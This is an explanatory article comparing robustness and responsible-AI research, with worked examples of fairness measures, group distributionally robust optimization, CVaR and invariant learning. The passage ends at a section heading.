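# Robustness and responsible AI: shared methods, shared failures and where the two agendas part

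## What do robustness and responsible AI each ask of a system?

Machine learning is a way of building software that learns to make predictions from examples. For instance, a model trained on thousands of past job applications and their outcomes can predict the outcome of a new one. Robustness researchers want such a model to keep working when its inputs or the population it is used on change. Responsible-AI researchers want the system to treat people fairly and not harm them. Several organisations count robustness as part of responsible AI, and the two agendas share methods and some failures, but a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

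Both are easiest to understand against the default way of training a model. A developer gathers n examples, each of which pairs an input x with a correct answer y, the label. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each wrong prediction, and training searches for the model h with the lowest average penalty on those examples:

R(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and the procedure empirical risk minimization (ERM). With a penalty of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, R(h) is the share of examples that the model gets wrong. Gupta, Suggala and colleagues (2023) point out in *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* that most applications need more than a low average. The average doesn't show which people the errors affect, which is a concern of fairness research. It is also a good forecast of error only on data that resemble the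 training data, a limitation that robustness research addresses.

### Robust to what?

NIST, the US standards agency, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework it is now revising. What this requires of a system depends largely on which circumstances are meant. According to *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), research communities use the word in different senses that overlap only a little. *BREEDS* (2020), which introduces a set of image-recognition tests, sorts earlier tests by whether they vary the source of the data, the frequency of subgroups, or the inputs themselves.

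A hospital might buy a tumour detector trained on slides from other hospitals, whose patients, staining and scanners differ slightly from its own. This difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts. One contains tissue slides from five hospitals and tests the model on a hospital left out of training. The usual score is average error in the new setting.

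A change in group proportions is a milder event. Every group in the new data also appeared in training, but the mix is different. Koh and colleagues describe both situations with one formula, in which each group or site d has its own data distribution P_d and a share q_d of the whole:

P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_D P_D

When proportions change, the shares change but each P_d stays the same. When the population is new, the test data come from sites whose share was zero in training, so the model has no examples from them. Real cases can combine the two. In one of the ten datasets, a model must classify land use in satellite images taken in later years than its training images, and must also do well in every region.

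Nobody knows in advance which mix of groups a model will encounter, so researchers usually judge this kind of robustness by worst-group error, the error rate on the group where the model does worst. On the satellite images, one model was right 55.3% of the time for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, so its worst-group accuracy is 32.8%. A test set made up mostly of images from the Americas would have hidden the low accuracy for Africa. Developers can also train a model to minimize its worst-case error directly, a technique called distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

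Small deliberate changes to an input are another matter, because they need no new population. Someone alters a few pixels, the picture looks the same to a person, and the model changes its answer. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) treats robustness in general as the difference between a system's correctness before and after a disturbance, and adversarial robustness as the case where the disturbance is hard to detect. A model h is robust in this sense at an input x if

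h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖x′ − x‖ measures the size of the change (the largest change to any single pixel, for example) and ε is the limit on it. An attacker can aim at particular people. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) includes among possible attacks the deliberate lowering of accuracy for one group, and notes that some attackers tamper with the training data instead of the input.

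Success against one kind of change is weak evidence of success against another, so a claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of change. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand corrupted images but fail on a new dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite imagery.

### What responsible AI covers

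Responsible AI covers work to make AI systems fair, safe, accountable, transparent and socially beneficial. The term has no universally accepted definition, as *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026) acknowledges before adopting one that centres on auditability and accountability. Only some definitions include robustness.

Gupta and colleagues treat robustness as part of responsible AI. They include fairness toward subgroups, robustness to distribution shift and resistance to attack as properties that a low average loss does not guarantee. Heller (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, likewise lists fairness, robustness, transparency and inclusion as the aims of one Google team. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) places robustness under safety, which it treats as a goal of responsible AI.

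Other definitions of responsible AI leave robustness out. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Virginia Dignum's principles as accountability, responsibility and transparency, which concern the conduct of developers and organisations at least as much as the behaviour of a model. The AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, has changed its list. The 2024 edition's dimensions were privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, security and safety, and fairness, according to *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) does include robustness, but it groups robustness with security and safety as means of controlling risk, separately from fairness, privacy and transparency, which it treats as things a system should achieve.

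Official documents on "trustworthy" AI tend to make the same separation. The OECD has one principle for "robustness, security and safety" and another for human rights, including fairness and privacy. The European Union's ethics guidelines, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes them, also make technical robustness and non-discrimination separate requirements. NIST puts robustness under "valid and reliable", attacks under "secure and resilient", and fairness under its own heading.

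If responsible AI is defined to include robustness, any gain in robustness counts as progress on responsible AI, even without evidence about how the model affects people. The informative comparison is between robustness and the other parts of responsible AI, especially fairness and avoiding harm.

### How a system can harm people

The most direct harm comes from a wrong prediction. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how MIDAS, an algorithm that Michigan used to detect unemployment-benefit fraud, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Russell would have been harmed just as much if the false accusations had been spread evenly across every group in the state.

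Better robustness would prevent some such errors. Raji and colleagues sorted 283 reported incidents from 2012 to 2021 by what had gone wrong. Their categories include robustness problems and failures under attack, but also design mistakes, missing safety features, overstated capabilities and tasks that no model could perform, such as inferring criminality from a face. They also complain that people working on fairness often assume the system works. Audits of hiring software, for example, check that groups pass at similar rates but rarely test whether the software can pick good employees.

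Unequal treatment is a harm in which one group fares worse than another without good reason. It often accompanies wrong predictions, as when face-recognition tools fail more often on darker-skinned women, but it can also occur without them. If managers have underrated one group's work for years, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reproduce the managers' prejudice when it scores new applicants, even though it makes no mistakes when measured against its labels.

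A system can also work correctly and still do harm because of what someone uses it for. Face recognition that identifies every person at a protest, with no errors and no difference between groups, still threatens their freedom to assemble. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) count the abuse of AI tools, such as making face-swapped videos, as a core topic of the field. They treat it as separate from generalization to new conditions, which their textbook covers at length, and from fairness, which it leaves out.

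### Measuring fairness between groups

Researchers have done more mathematical work on unequal treatment than on any of the other harms, and their measures of it conflict. For example, suppose a model screens job applicants from two groups of 100. Group 1 has 60 qualified applicants, and the model accepts 54 of them along with 4 of the 40 unqualified. Group 2 has 30 qualified applicants, and the model accepts 18 of them along with 7 of the 70 unqualified.

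| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (accepted, out of all) | 58/100 = 58% | 25/100 = 25% | 33 points |
| True-positive rate (accepted, out of the qualified) | 54/60 = 90% | 18/30 = 60% | 30 points |
| False-positive rate (accepted, out of the unqualified) | 4/40 = 10% | 7/70 = 10% | none |
| Error rate (wrong decisions, out of all) | (6 + 4)/100 = 10% | (12 + 7)/100 = 19% | 9 points |

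ERM works on none of these rows. It works on the pooled figure, 29 mistakes in 200 decisions, or 14.5%.

Demographic parity, also called independence, requires equal acceptance rates, and the model misses it by 33 points. A rule of thumb in US discrimination law calls for a ratio of at least 80% between the two rates; here it is 43%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take qualifications into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, so that a qualified person has the same chance of acceptance in either group. The model fails this too, since it rejects 10% of qualified people in group 1 and 40% in group 2. Equalized odds also requires equal false-positive rates. The model meets that condition but fails equalized odds overall because its true-positive rates differ. Some papers, such as *A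 Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), treat equal accuracy as a fairness measure, and the model's accuracy gap is only 9 points.

These four measures track different things, as two attempted repairs show. Suppose the employer accepts 33 more people from group 2, all of them unqualified. Both groups are now accepted at a rate of 58%, so demographic parity holds exactly. Qualified people in group 2 have gained nothing, because their true-positive rate is still 60%, while the group's false-positive rate has risen to 57% and its error rate to 52%. Hardt and colleagues make this objection in general terms and add that it can happen without malice, when a developer has little training data on one group. They also object that demographic parity would forbid a perfect model, which in this example would accept 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 2.

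Suppose instead that the model accepts 27 of the 30 qualified people in group 2 and nothing else changes. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both hold, and each group has an error rate of 10%. The acceptance rates still differ, at 58% and 34%.

Whether that remaining gap is unjust depends on why fewer people in group 2 count as qualified, which the table does not show. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own measures, which use only the statistics of group, label and prediction. If prejudiced managers decide who is labelled "qualified", equal opportunity will reflect their prejudice. Someone who distrusts the label therefore has a reason to prefer demographic parity, which does not use it, despite the objections. These measures all compare groups, whereas individual fairness requires similar predictions for people who are similar for the task.

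### Shortcuts

One kind of flaw can make a model both fragile and unfair. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. The term also covers the features these rules rely on. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* raises the possibility that a hospital X-rays all its COVID-19 patients on one machine in a dedicated ward. A model can then learn to recognise the machine's signature in the image and report COVID-19 whenever it appears. The model would be highly accurate at that hospital, but the signature would not help it detect COVID-19 at the next one.

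*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formalizes this by splitting the input into a core part (the state of the lungs) and a spurious part (the machine's signature). In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but once the model is in use, the spurious part carries none. ERM does not discourage a model from using the spurious part, because using it lowers the average training loss.

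The spurious feature can also be a personal attribute, such as gender or race. According to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), models sometimes rely on these attributes and make systematic errors on minority groups as a result, which a high average accuracy can hide. Heller gives an example from medical imaging, where some models rely on signs of a patient's age rather than signs of disease.

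Removing such a shortcut could serve both agendas, but a system can be robust without being fair. The hiring model might accept 90% of qualified people in group 1 and 60% in group 2 every year and in every city where employers use it. Its acceptance rates would then be stable but still unequal.

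## Why can fairness be written as a worst-case robustness problem?

A company that sells speech-recognition software has two reasons to make it work well for people with a regional accent. Those customers deserve a product that understands them, and they may make up a larger share of sales next year. Training the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it serves worst addresses both concerns. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) makes the same case for patients grouped by which medical tests they have had. The relative sizes of these groups may change as doctors' testing habits change.

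The objective replaces the average in ERM with a maximum. Suppose a developer attaches a weight wᵢ to each of the n training examples, with no negative weights and a total of 1, and decides which weightings the model should withstand. The set of those weightings, W, is the uncertainty set. Training then solves

min over h of [ max over w in W of w₁ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + wₙℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ) ]

The formula describes a game in which the developer chooses a model h, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weighting in W that makes h's loss as high as possible. Gupta and colleagues call every problem of this form a "responsible AI game", and show that several well-known training methods differ only in what the opponent may do.

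| Method | Weightings open to the opponent | What the developer minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Equal weights only | Average loss |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Any with no weight above 1/(αn) | Average loss of the worst fraction α of examples |
| Divergence-ball DRO | Any within a set distance of equal weights | Worst average loss over nearby weightings |
| Group DRO | Equal weights within one group, zero elsewhere | Loss of the worst group |

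With α = 0.2 and 1,000 examples, CVaR caps each weight at 1/200, so the opponent's best choice is to put equal weight on the 200 examples with the highest losses. A common distance for the divergence ball is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (nwᵢ − 1)², which is zero when all weights are equal.

In group DRO, letting the opponent mix the groups would make no difference, because a weighted average of group losses can't exceed the largest of them. The fairness goal of keeping a model's loss at or below c in every group is therefore equivalent to the robustness goal of keeping its average loss at or below c for every mix of those groups. The robustness goal implies the fairness goal because a mix may consist of one group alone.

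The choice of W can change which model a developer selects. Suppose the developer tests two candidates on 900 people from one group and 100 from another.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the larger group | 45 of 900 (5%) | 72 of 900 (8%) |
| Mistakes in the smaller group | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Average error | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Worst-group error | 30% | 20% |

A developer who uses ERM will choose A, and one who uses group DRO will choose B.

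### Training for the worst group

During training the worst group can change, because reducing one group's loss may raise another's. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that adjusts the groups' weights as it goes:

1. Give each group g a weight q_g, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw a training example from one of the groups and compute the model's loss ℓ on it.
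3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q × ℓ), where η_q is a small step size. A high loss raises the weight more than a low one.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Change the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the example, with a step in proportion to the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ × q_g × ∇ℓ.
6. Return to step 2 with a new example.

Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable to put all the weight on the worst group at each iteration, as an earlier algorithm did. Training with their own algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

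Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, use a similar update that is easier to follow by hand. Weights start at the groups' population shares. In each round, a "learner" finds the model with the lowest weighted error, and a "regulator" then multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's error). If A and B are the only models available and η is 1, the smaller group's weight rises from 10% to 12.5%, 15.5%, 19.0% and 23.2%. Model B has the lower weighted error once that weight passes 3/13, or about 23.1%, so the learner picks A for four rounds and B from the fifth onward. The final system chooses at random among the models from all the rounds, so after many rounds it almost always chooses B.

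Diana and colleagues prove that (ln K)/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the highest error among K groups within ε of the lowest achievable. For two groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds. The proof assumes the learner finds the best model every time, which is realistic for linear regression but not for neural networks.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on neural networks that tend to learn shortcuts. One task was to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a model could score well on average by associating blond hair with women. At first, group DRO did not help, and accuracy on new photographs from the worst group was 41.1%, the same as with ERM. The networks were so large that they fitted the training data almost perfectly, and a model with zero training loss in every group is already optimal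 under both objectives.

The remedy was regularization, which means keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalizing large parameters or stopping training early. With tuned regularization, group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy on the worst group, against 47.8% for ERM, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 63.7% to 91.4% on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and from 66.4% to 77.7% on a task about whether sentences contradict each other. Giving small groups a larger fixed weight did almost as well on the two photograph tasks, but reached 64.8% on the sentence task, below ERM.

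These gains depend on having enough examples of each group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the warning that a low training loss for a minority group does not guarantee accuracy on new data. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which covers lung scans, one group had five training examples. On small datasets the weights could concentrate on a single hard group, so the paper adds a term that keeps them closer to equal.

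### When badly served users leave

Group DRO needs a group label for each training example, and many services don't have these labels. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers services without these labels and studies a fairness problem that grows over time. People whom a product serves badly tend to stop using it, so the company collects less data from them, and the next model serves them even worse.

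In their model of this process, group k has N_k users and suffers an average loss R_k. A fraction ν(R_k) of them stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b_k newcomers arrive:

next N_k = N_k × ν(R_k) + b_k

Suppose the company uses model A, and each group loses a fraction of its users every month equal to its error rate. Then 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group stay each month. If the smaller group supplies 10% of newcomers, its share of users settles at 1.8%. With model B it would settle at 4.3%. A company that retrained by ERM on its remaining users would then have even less reason to reduce the smaller group's errors.

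This can happen even if the service starts out fair. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a service that must choose one number for two equally large groups, one wanting −1 and the other 1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and the one they want. ERM chooses 0, which treats both groups alike. But if chance makes one group slightly larger, ERM's choice moves toward that group, and more users in the other group leave the service. Under the example's retention rule, the choice keeps drifting until it suits only one group.

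Divergence-ball distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can limit every group's loss without data on who belongs to which group. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the users, a chi-squared ball of radius (1/α − 1)² around the data distribution contains each group's distribution. The worst-case loss over the ball is therefore an upper limit on every group's loss. In a simulation with two groups, the minority's accuracy under empirical risk minimization collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, whereas DRO kept it at about 80%.

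They also built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, and had 1,000 online workers use them to retype tweets in one dialect or the other. On the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Results on the Standard-American English tweets declined slightly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers simulated the long-run effects from survey answers. Workers also seem to have liked the system for completing slang, which the training loss did not specifically reward.

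### The link to Rawls

Hashimoto and colleagues present their method as an instance of John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they would adopt the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. If accuracy is the good to distribute and the group with the highest loss is the least advantaged, the principle becomes the minimax objective. Rawls also thought this arrangement would be stable because minorities would consent to it. In Hashimoto and colleagues' setting, the equivalent of consent is continuing to use the product.

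Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, contrasts this with ERM, which resembles utilitarianism in letting many small gains outweigh a few large losses. Choosing A over B, for instance, spares 27 people in the larger group a mistake at the cost of 10 more mistakes in the smaller one. Group DRO is itself only partly Rawlsian. It gives priority to the worst-off group, but averages losses within each group, so someone with poor results in a well-served group gets no special protection. Rigobon also studies a compromise between the average and the worst individual loss:

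(1/λ) × log[ (1/n) × (exp(λℓ₁) + … + exp(λℓₙ)) ]

When λ is close to zero, this is nearly the average loss, and when λ is very large, it is nearly the loss of the worst-off person.

The minimax approach has an advantage over requiring equal errors because it leaves no group with a higher error rate, as Diana and colleagues point out. If some model gives every group an error rate of 20%, the minimax model's worst group has an error rate of at most 20%, and so does every other group. With three or more groups, there may be several minimax models that treat the remaining groups differently. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) chooses among them by minimizing the second-highest group error, then the third, and so on.

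This leaves out much of Rawls's theory, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the theory puts basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity ahead of the difference principle, which concerns income, wealth and powers. Rigobon assumes that those prior conditions hold but concedes that they may not in real societies.

Rawls's argument for helping the worst off is also weaker against some alternatives than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, one of its conditions fails when the alternative guarantees everyone basic liberties, opportunities and an adequate minimum. Diana and colleagues offer a close counterpart in machine learning, a version of their method that minimizes average error while keeping every group's error under a chosen limit. A 25% limit would rule out model A, but a 30%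 limit would allow it, and A would then be chosen for its lower average error. Hashimoto and colleagues mention further objections to Rawls, including that he assumes extreme aversion to risk, but do not try to settle the debate. Someone who rejects the priority of the worst off would need a reason other than Rawls's argument to prefer B.

### Why CVaR can choose the same model as ERM

CVaR and divergence-ball DRO are both meant to protect badly served people without naming their groups, but they largely fail to do so for yes-or-no decisions judged by error rate. In the example of 1,000 people, the worst-off fifth is 200 people, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. Model A makes 75 mistakes, so its worst-off fifth consists of those 75 people and 125 others with no loss, and its CVaR is 75/200 = 0.375. Model B makes 92 mistakes, so its CVaR is 92/200 = 0.46. Minimising CVaR therefore selects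 A, even though A makes mistakes on 30% of the smaller group.

This happens with any pair of models. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that under this scoring, known as zero-one loss,

CVaR = min{1, average error / α}

as long as the model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input. The deterministic model with the lowest average error then also has the lowest CVaR, so ERM has already found the best one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had proved a similar theorem for a broad family of divergence balls, including chi-squared. If the worst-case loss of the better model is below 1, divergence-ball DRO and ERM rank two models the same way.

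The opponent can weight each example separately, and every mistake carries the same loss, so the opponent shifts weight onto mistakes wherever they occur. The result depends only on the number of mistakes, not on whether 75 mistakes fall evenly on everyone or mostly on one small group.

The upper bounds on group loss still hold, but they can be too loose to be useful. *Contextures* (2025) states that worst-group loss is at most CVaR, which is at most the chi-squared DRO loss, when α and the radius are set to suit the smallest group. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, CVaR with α = 0.1 is 0.75 for model A and 0.92 for model B. Their true worst-group errors are 0.30 and 0.20, so the bounds are far too high and rank the models in the wrong order. The chi-squared DRO loss is 1 for both models, because Hashimoto and colleagues' formula gives the ball a radius of 81, which lets the opponent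 put all the weight on mistakes.

In practice, though, developers rarely train on zero-one loss, because it gives no gradient to follow. They use smoother losses that also depend on the model's confidence, and with these losses DRO and ERM can produce different models. Hu and colleagues doubt that this helps with classification. They show that training with divergence-ball DRO amounts to ERM with a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers without generally making it robust to a changed population. Gupta and colleagues are more hopeful. They prove that the most accurate classifier is also optimal for a wide range of their games when there are two classes and no limits on data or the choice of model, but they argue that the worst-case objective can still help when data are limited.

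Hashimoto and colleagues trained on smooth losses, and their results are consistent with this. They warned against using their method for loans, criminality or admissions, where the people distributionally robust optimization (DRO) protects may not be the groups known to suffer discrimination.

### Naming the groups

Named groups change the result because they restrict the opponent. To give more weight to the 30 people in the smaller group whom model A gets wrong, the opponent must give the same extra weight to the 70 whom A gets right. The result now depends on how concentrated each model's mistakes are in any one group, and model B does better.

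Hu and colleagues recommend grouping the data by what a user expects to change, such as the time or place of collection. In one experiment they grouped examples by label and measured error under the worst change in label frequencies within a set limit. On a census dataset this error was 30.4% for both ERM and ordinary divergence-ball DRO, but 19.1% for the grouped version. Average error was higher with the grouped version, at 18.7% compared with 15.3% under ERM. The grouped version did best on seven of eight datasets. However, somebody has to decide which groups matter, and the method doesn't protect a group that nobody specified.

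### Choosing a model at random

Another way around the theorem is to give up deterministic models. Zhai and colleagues describe five models that are each right on 90% of examples and make their mistakes on different ones, so at least four of the five are right on any given example. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1, because the worst tenth of its examples are all mistakes. If the system picks one of the five at random for each decision, nobody faces more than a 20% chance of a mistake, and CVaR falls to 0.2. Average error is still 10%, but the risk is spread over more people.

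Zhai and colleagues note that if a lender chooses a model at random for each credit card application, an applicant could reapply until a favourable model came up. They also found that their ensembles improved results for the worst-off examples by reducing accuracy in the majority group, and that achieving the lowest CVaR doesn't guarantee the lowest worst-group loss.

A majority vote avoids having to pick a model at random, and in the five-model example it would be right every time. Gupta and colleagues train a series of models, each on a weighting where the earlier ones do badly, and combine them into a majority vote. They show that, for decisions with two options, the vote's worst-case error is at most twice that of picking one of the models at random.

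They tested the approach on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, with four groups defined by race and gender. They also tested it on two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the groups were 10 and 100 kinds of object. The table gives worst-group error for one of their two ensemble methods and for the methods they compared it with.

| Groups known in training | Method | COMPAS | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
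|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 34.6% | 27.0% | 66.0% |
| None | Ensemble | 32.5% | 23.4% | 63.8% |
| Some | Group DRO | 32.7% | 25.2% | 64.0% |
| Some | Ensemble | 32.3% | 24.0% | 58.9% |
| All | Group DRO | 32.2% | 21.7% | 57.0% |
| All | Ensemble | 32.3% | 20.3% | 52.9% |

Average error hardly changed. On CIFAR-100 it was 27.1% for ERM and 27.9% for the ensemble that knew all the groups. Knowing the groups cut the ensemble's worst-group error on that dataset by a further 11 points, which is consistent with the argument for naming them.

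The evidence is weaker for groups of people. COMPAS is the only one of these datasets that has them, and the improvement over ERM there was about two points. Knowing the groups made almost no difference. AdaBoost, a much older way of combining models, reached 32.6% without group information.

### Fairness measures outside the framework

Gupta and colleagues state that their framework includes minimax group fairness but not demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity. The last three criteria require rates to be equal across groups, whereas a minimax objective only reduces the largest loss. Model B, for example, has the lower worst-group error of the two candidates but still leaves a 12-point gap between the groups.

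A developer can bring the two approaches closer by changing which mistakes count. Diana and colleagues adapt their method to false-positive rates by counting only mistakes on people whose true label is negative. They then minimize overall error while keeping every group's false-positive rate within a limit. Minimizing the worst false-positive rate alone would be useless, since a model that rejects everyone has a rate of zero. The result can still violate equalized odds. With a limit of 10%, for example, one group could have a false-positive rate of 1% and another 10%, a difference that equalized odds forbids.

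## When does robustness to a changed population imply fairness?

The worst-case framework does not cover equalized odds, but other robustness methods come closer. Invariant learning uses data from several environments, such as hospitals, countries or years. The developer looks for patterns that hold in all of them and hopes they will also hold in a new one. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, show that several of these methods become fairness methods if the developer treats demographic groups as the environments.

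### Environments as groups

The same algorithm can make predictions comparable across hospitals or between men and women. The kind of fairness it produces depends on which quantity training makes equal across the groups.

| Quantity made equal across environments | Robustness method | Matching fairness measure |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Risk extrapolation | Equal loss for every group |
| Average label among inputs that the model represents the same way | Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | Sufficiency |
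| Average prediction among examples with the same label | Class-conditional alignment | Equalized odds |
| Average prediction overall | Marginal alignment | Demographic parity |

IRM is the best known of these methods. It splits a model into a part Φ, which turns each input into a short numerical summary, and a simple classifier that makes a prediction from the summary. Φ should satisfy

average of y when Φ(x) = h in environment 1 = average of y when Φ(x) = h in environment 2

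for every possible summary h. If the environments are men and women, patients with the same summary must have the same chance of being sick whatever their sex. Fairness researchers call this property sufficiency. Checking it for every h is impractical, so IRM adds a penalty to the training loss instead. The penalty is large when some environment could lower its own loss by rescaling the model's output, and zero when the same scale already suits every environment.

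*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) arrives at similar pairings and suggests using invariant methods for fairness by race, gender and age. *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) proves that a single invariance condition gives its model both multi-calibration and the lowest achievable worst-case error across environments, including unseen ones. Multi-calibration means that in every environment, the average outcome at each score matches that score. The proof requires training environments diverse enough to reveal every feature whose relation to the label can change.

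Training a model for invariance across environments gives fairness only between the groups that served as environments. A model trained for invariance across hospitals, for example, may not be fair between men and women. Creager and colleagues add that robustness researchers choose what to equalize based on the data they expect to encounter, while fairness researchers choose based on what would be fair in the context.

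Environments, like groups, are often unlabelled, so Creager and colleagues devised a way to infer them. They train an ordinary model, split the training examples into two environments chosen so that the patterns the model learned differ as much as possible between them, and then train a new model to be invariant across the two. They tested this on census records, resampled so that 94% of men and 6% of women had high incomes in the training data, with the reverse in the test data. ERM's test accuracy was 31.1%, against 78.8% for the new method, which was given no information about which attributes were sensitive. Both figures are optimistic because the researchers tuned each method on test data.

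The method also depends on the ordinary model having learned the shortcut. In a digit-recognition task where ERM already relied on shape rather than a misleading colour, inferring environments made the results worse. Creager and colleagues also cite a large comparison on images in which no invariant method consistently beat carefully tuned ERM.

### When the link between sex and disease changes

Robustness and fairness are more closely connected when the association between a group and the label changes. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) studies a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. If most sick patients in the training data are women and most healthy ones are men, the model can do well by recognising a patient's sex. This shortcut is unfair to sick men and stops working when the association weakens.

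They make four assumptions:

- Pneumonia and sex both affect the X-ray, and neither causes the other. Their association has some outside source, such as the way a hospital selects patients. Researchers call this setting anti-causal, because the model predicts a cause (the disease) from its effect (the image).
- Pneumonia affects the image only through certain features, X\*, which sex does not affect. The model can recover X\* from the image.
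- Populations differ only in the share of women among the sick and the share of women among the healthy. The proportion of patients who are sick stays the same, and so does the way disease and sex appear in an image.
- Every combination of sex and disease that occurs in use also appears in the training data.

Separation requires that, among patients with the same true diagnosis, the model's scores have the same distribution for both sexes. For yes-or-no predictions, separation is called equalized odds. Risk invariance requires the model to have the same expected loss on every population that differs only in the two shares. Makar and D'Amour prove that separation implies risk invariance.

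To see why, suppose 30% of patients are sick. Let s be the share of women among the sick and t the share of women among the healthy, and write L for the average loss in each of the four cells of sex and diagnosis. The expected loss is

R = 0.3 × [s × L(sick women) + (1 − s) × L(sick men)] + 0.7 × [t × L(healthy women) + (1 − t) × L(healthy men)]

The four cell losses are the same in every population because, for example, X-rays of sick women look the same everywhere. Only s and t can change. Under separation, sick women and sick men have the same distribution of scores and the same label, so L(sick women) = L(sick men). The first bracket then equals that common value whatever s is. By the same reasoning, the second bracket doesn't depend on t, so R is constant.

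The table applies the formula to two models, with each mistake counting as a loss of 1. A "matching" share of 90% means that 90% of the sick are women and 90% of the healthy are men, as in training.

| | Shortcut model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Error on sick women | 10% | 16% |
| Error on sick men | 30% | 16% |
| Error on healthy women | 30% | 16% |
| Error on healthy men | 10% | 16% |
| Total error, matching share 90% | 12% | 16% |
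| Total error, matching share 50% | 20% | 16% |
| Total error, matching share 10% | 28% | 16% |

The shortcut model's error in training is 0.3 × (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%) + 0.7 × (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10%) = 12%. Its error rises by 16 points when the matching share drops from 90% to 10%, which is the change in the share (0.8) times the gap in error between the sexes (20 points).

The steady model is four points less accurate than the shortcut model on the training population but twelve points more accurate on the reversed one. The shortcut model is more accurate only while the matching share stays above 70%. Developers often treat fairness as requiring a loss of accuracy, but a developer who doesn't expect the share to stay above 70% has a reason to want separation even without caring about fairness.

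For yes-or-no predictions judged by error rate, robustness to a changed population also implies fairness. When the share of women among the sick changes and nothing else does, total error stays constant only if the model misses sick women and sick men equally often. For the same reason, it must give false alarms equally often for healthy women and healthy men.

When a model outputs scores, though, risk invariance is weaker than separation. Makar and D'Amour use the logistic loss, which for a sick patient is −log of the score, the predicted probability of sickness. Suppose every sick woman gets a score of 0.8, while half of sick men get 0.64 and the other half get 1. The average loss is −log 0.8 for both groups, since 0.64 = 0.8². If healthy men and women also have equal average losses, the model is risk-invariant. But a hospital that treats everyone scoring above 0.7 would treat all the sick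 women and only half the sick men.

### The best risk-invariant model

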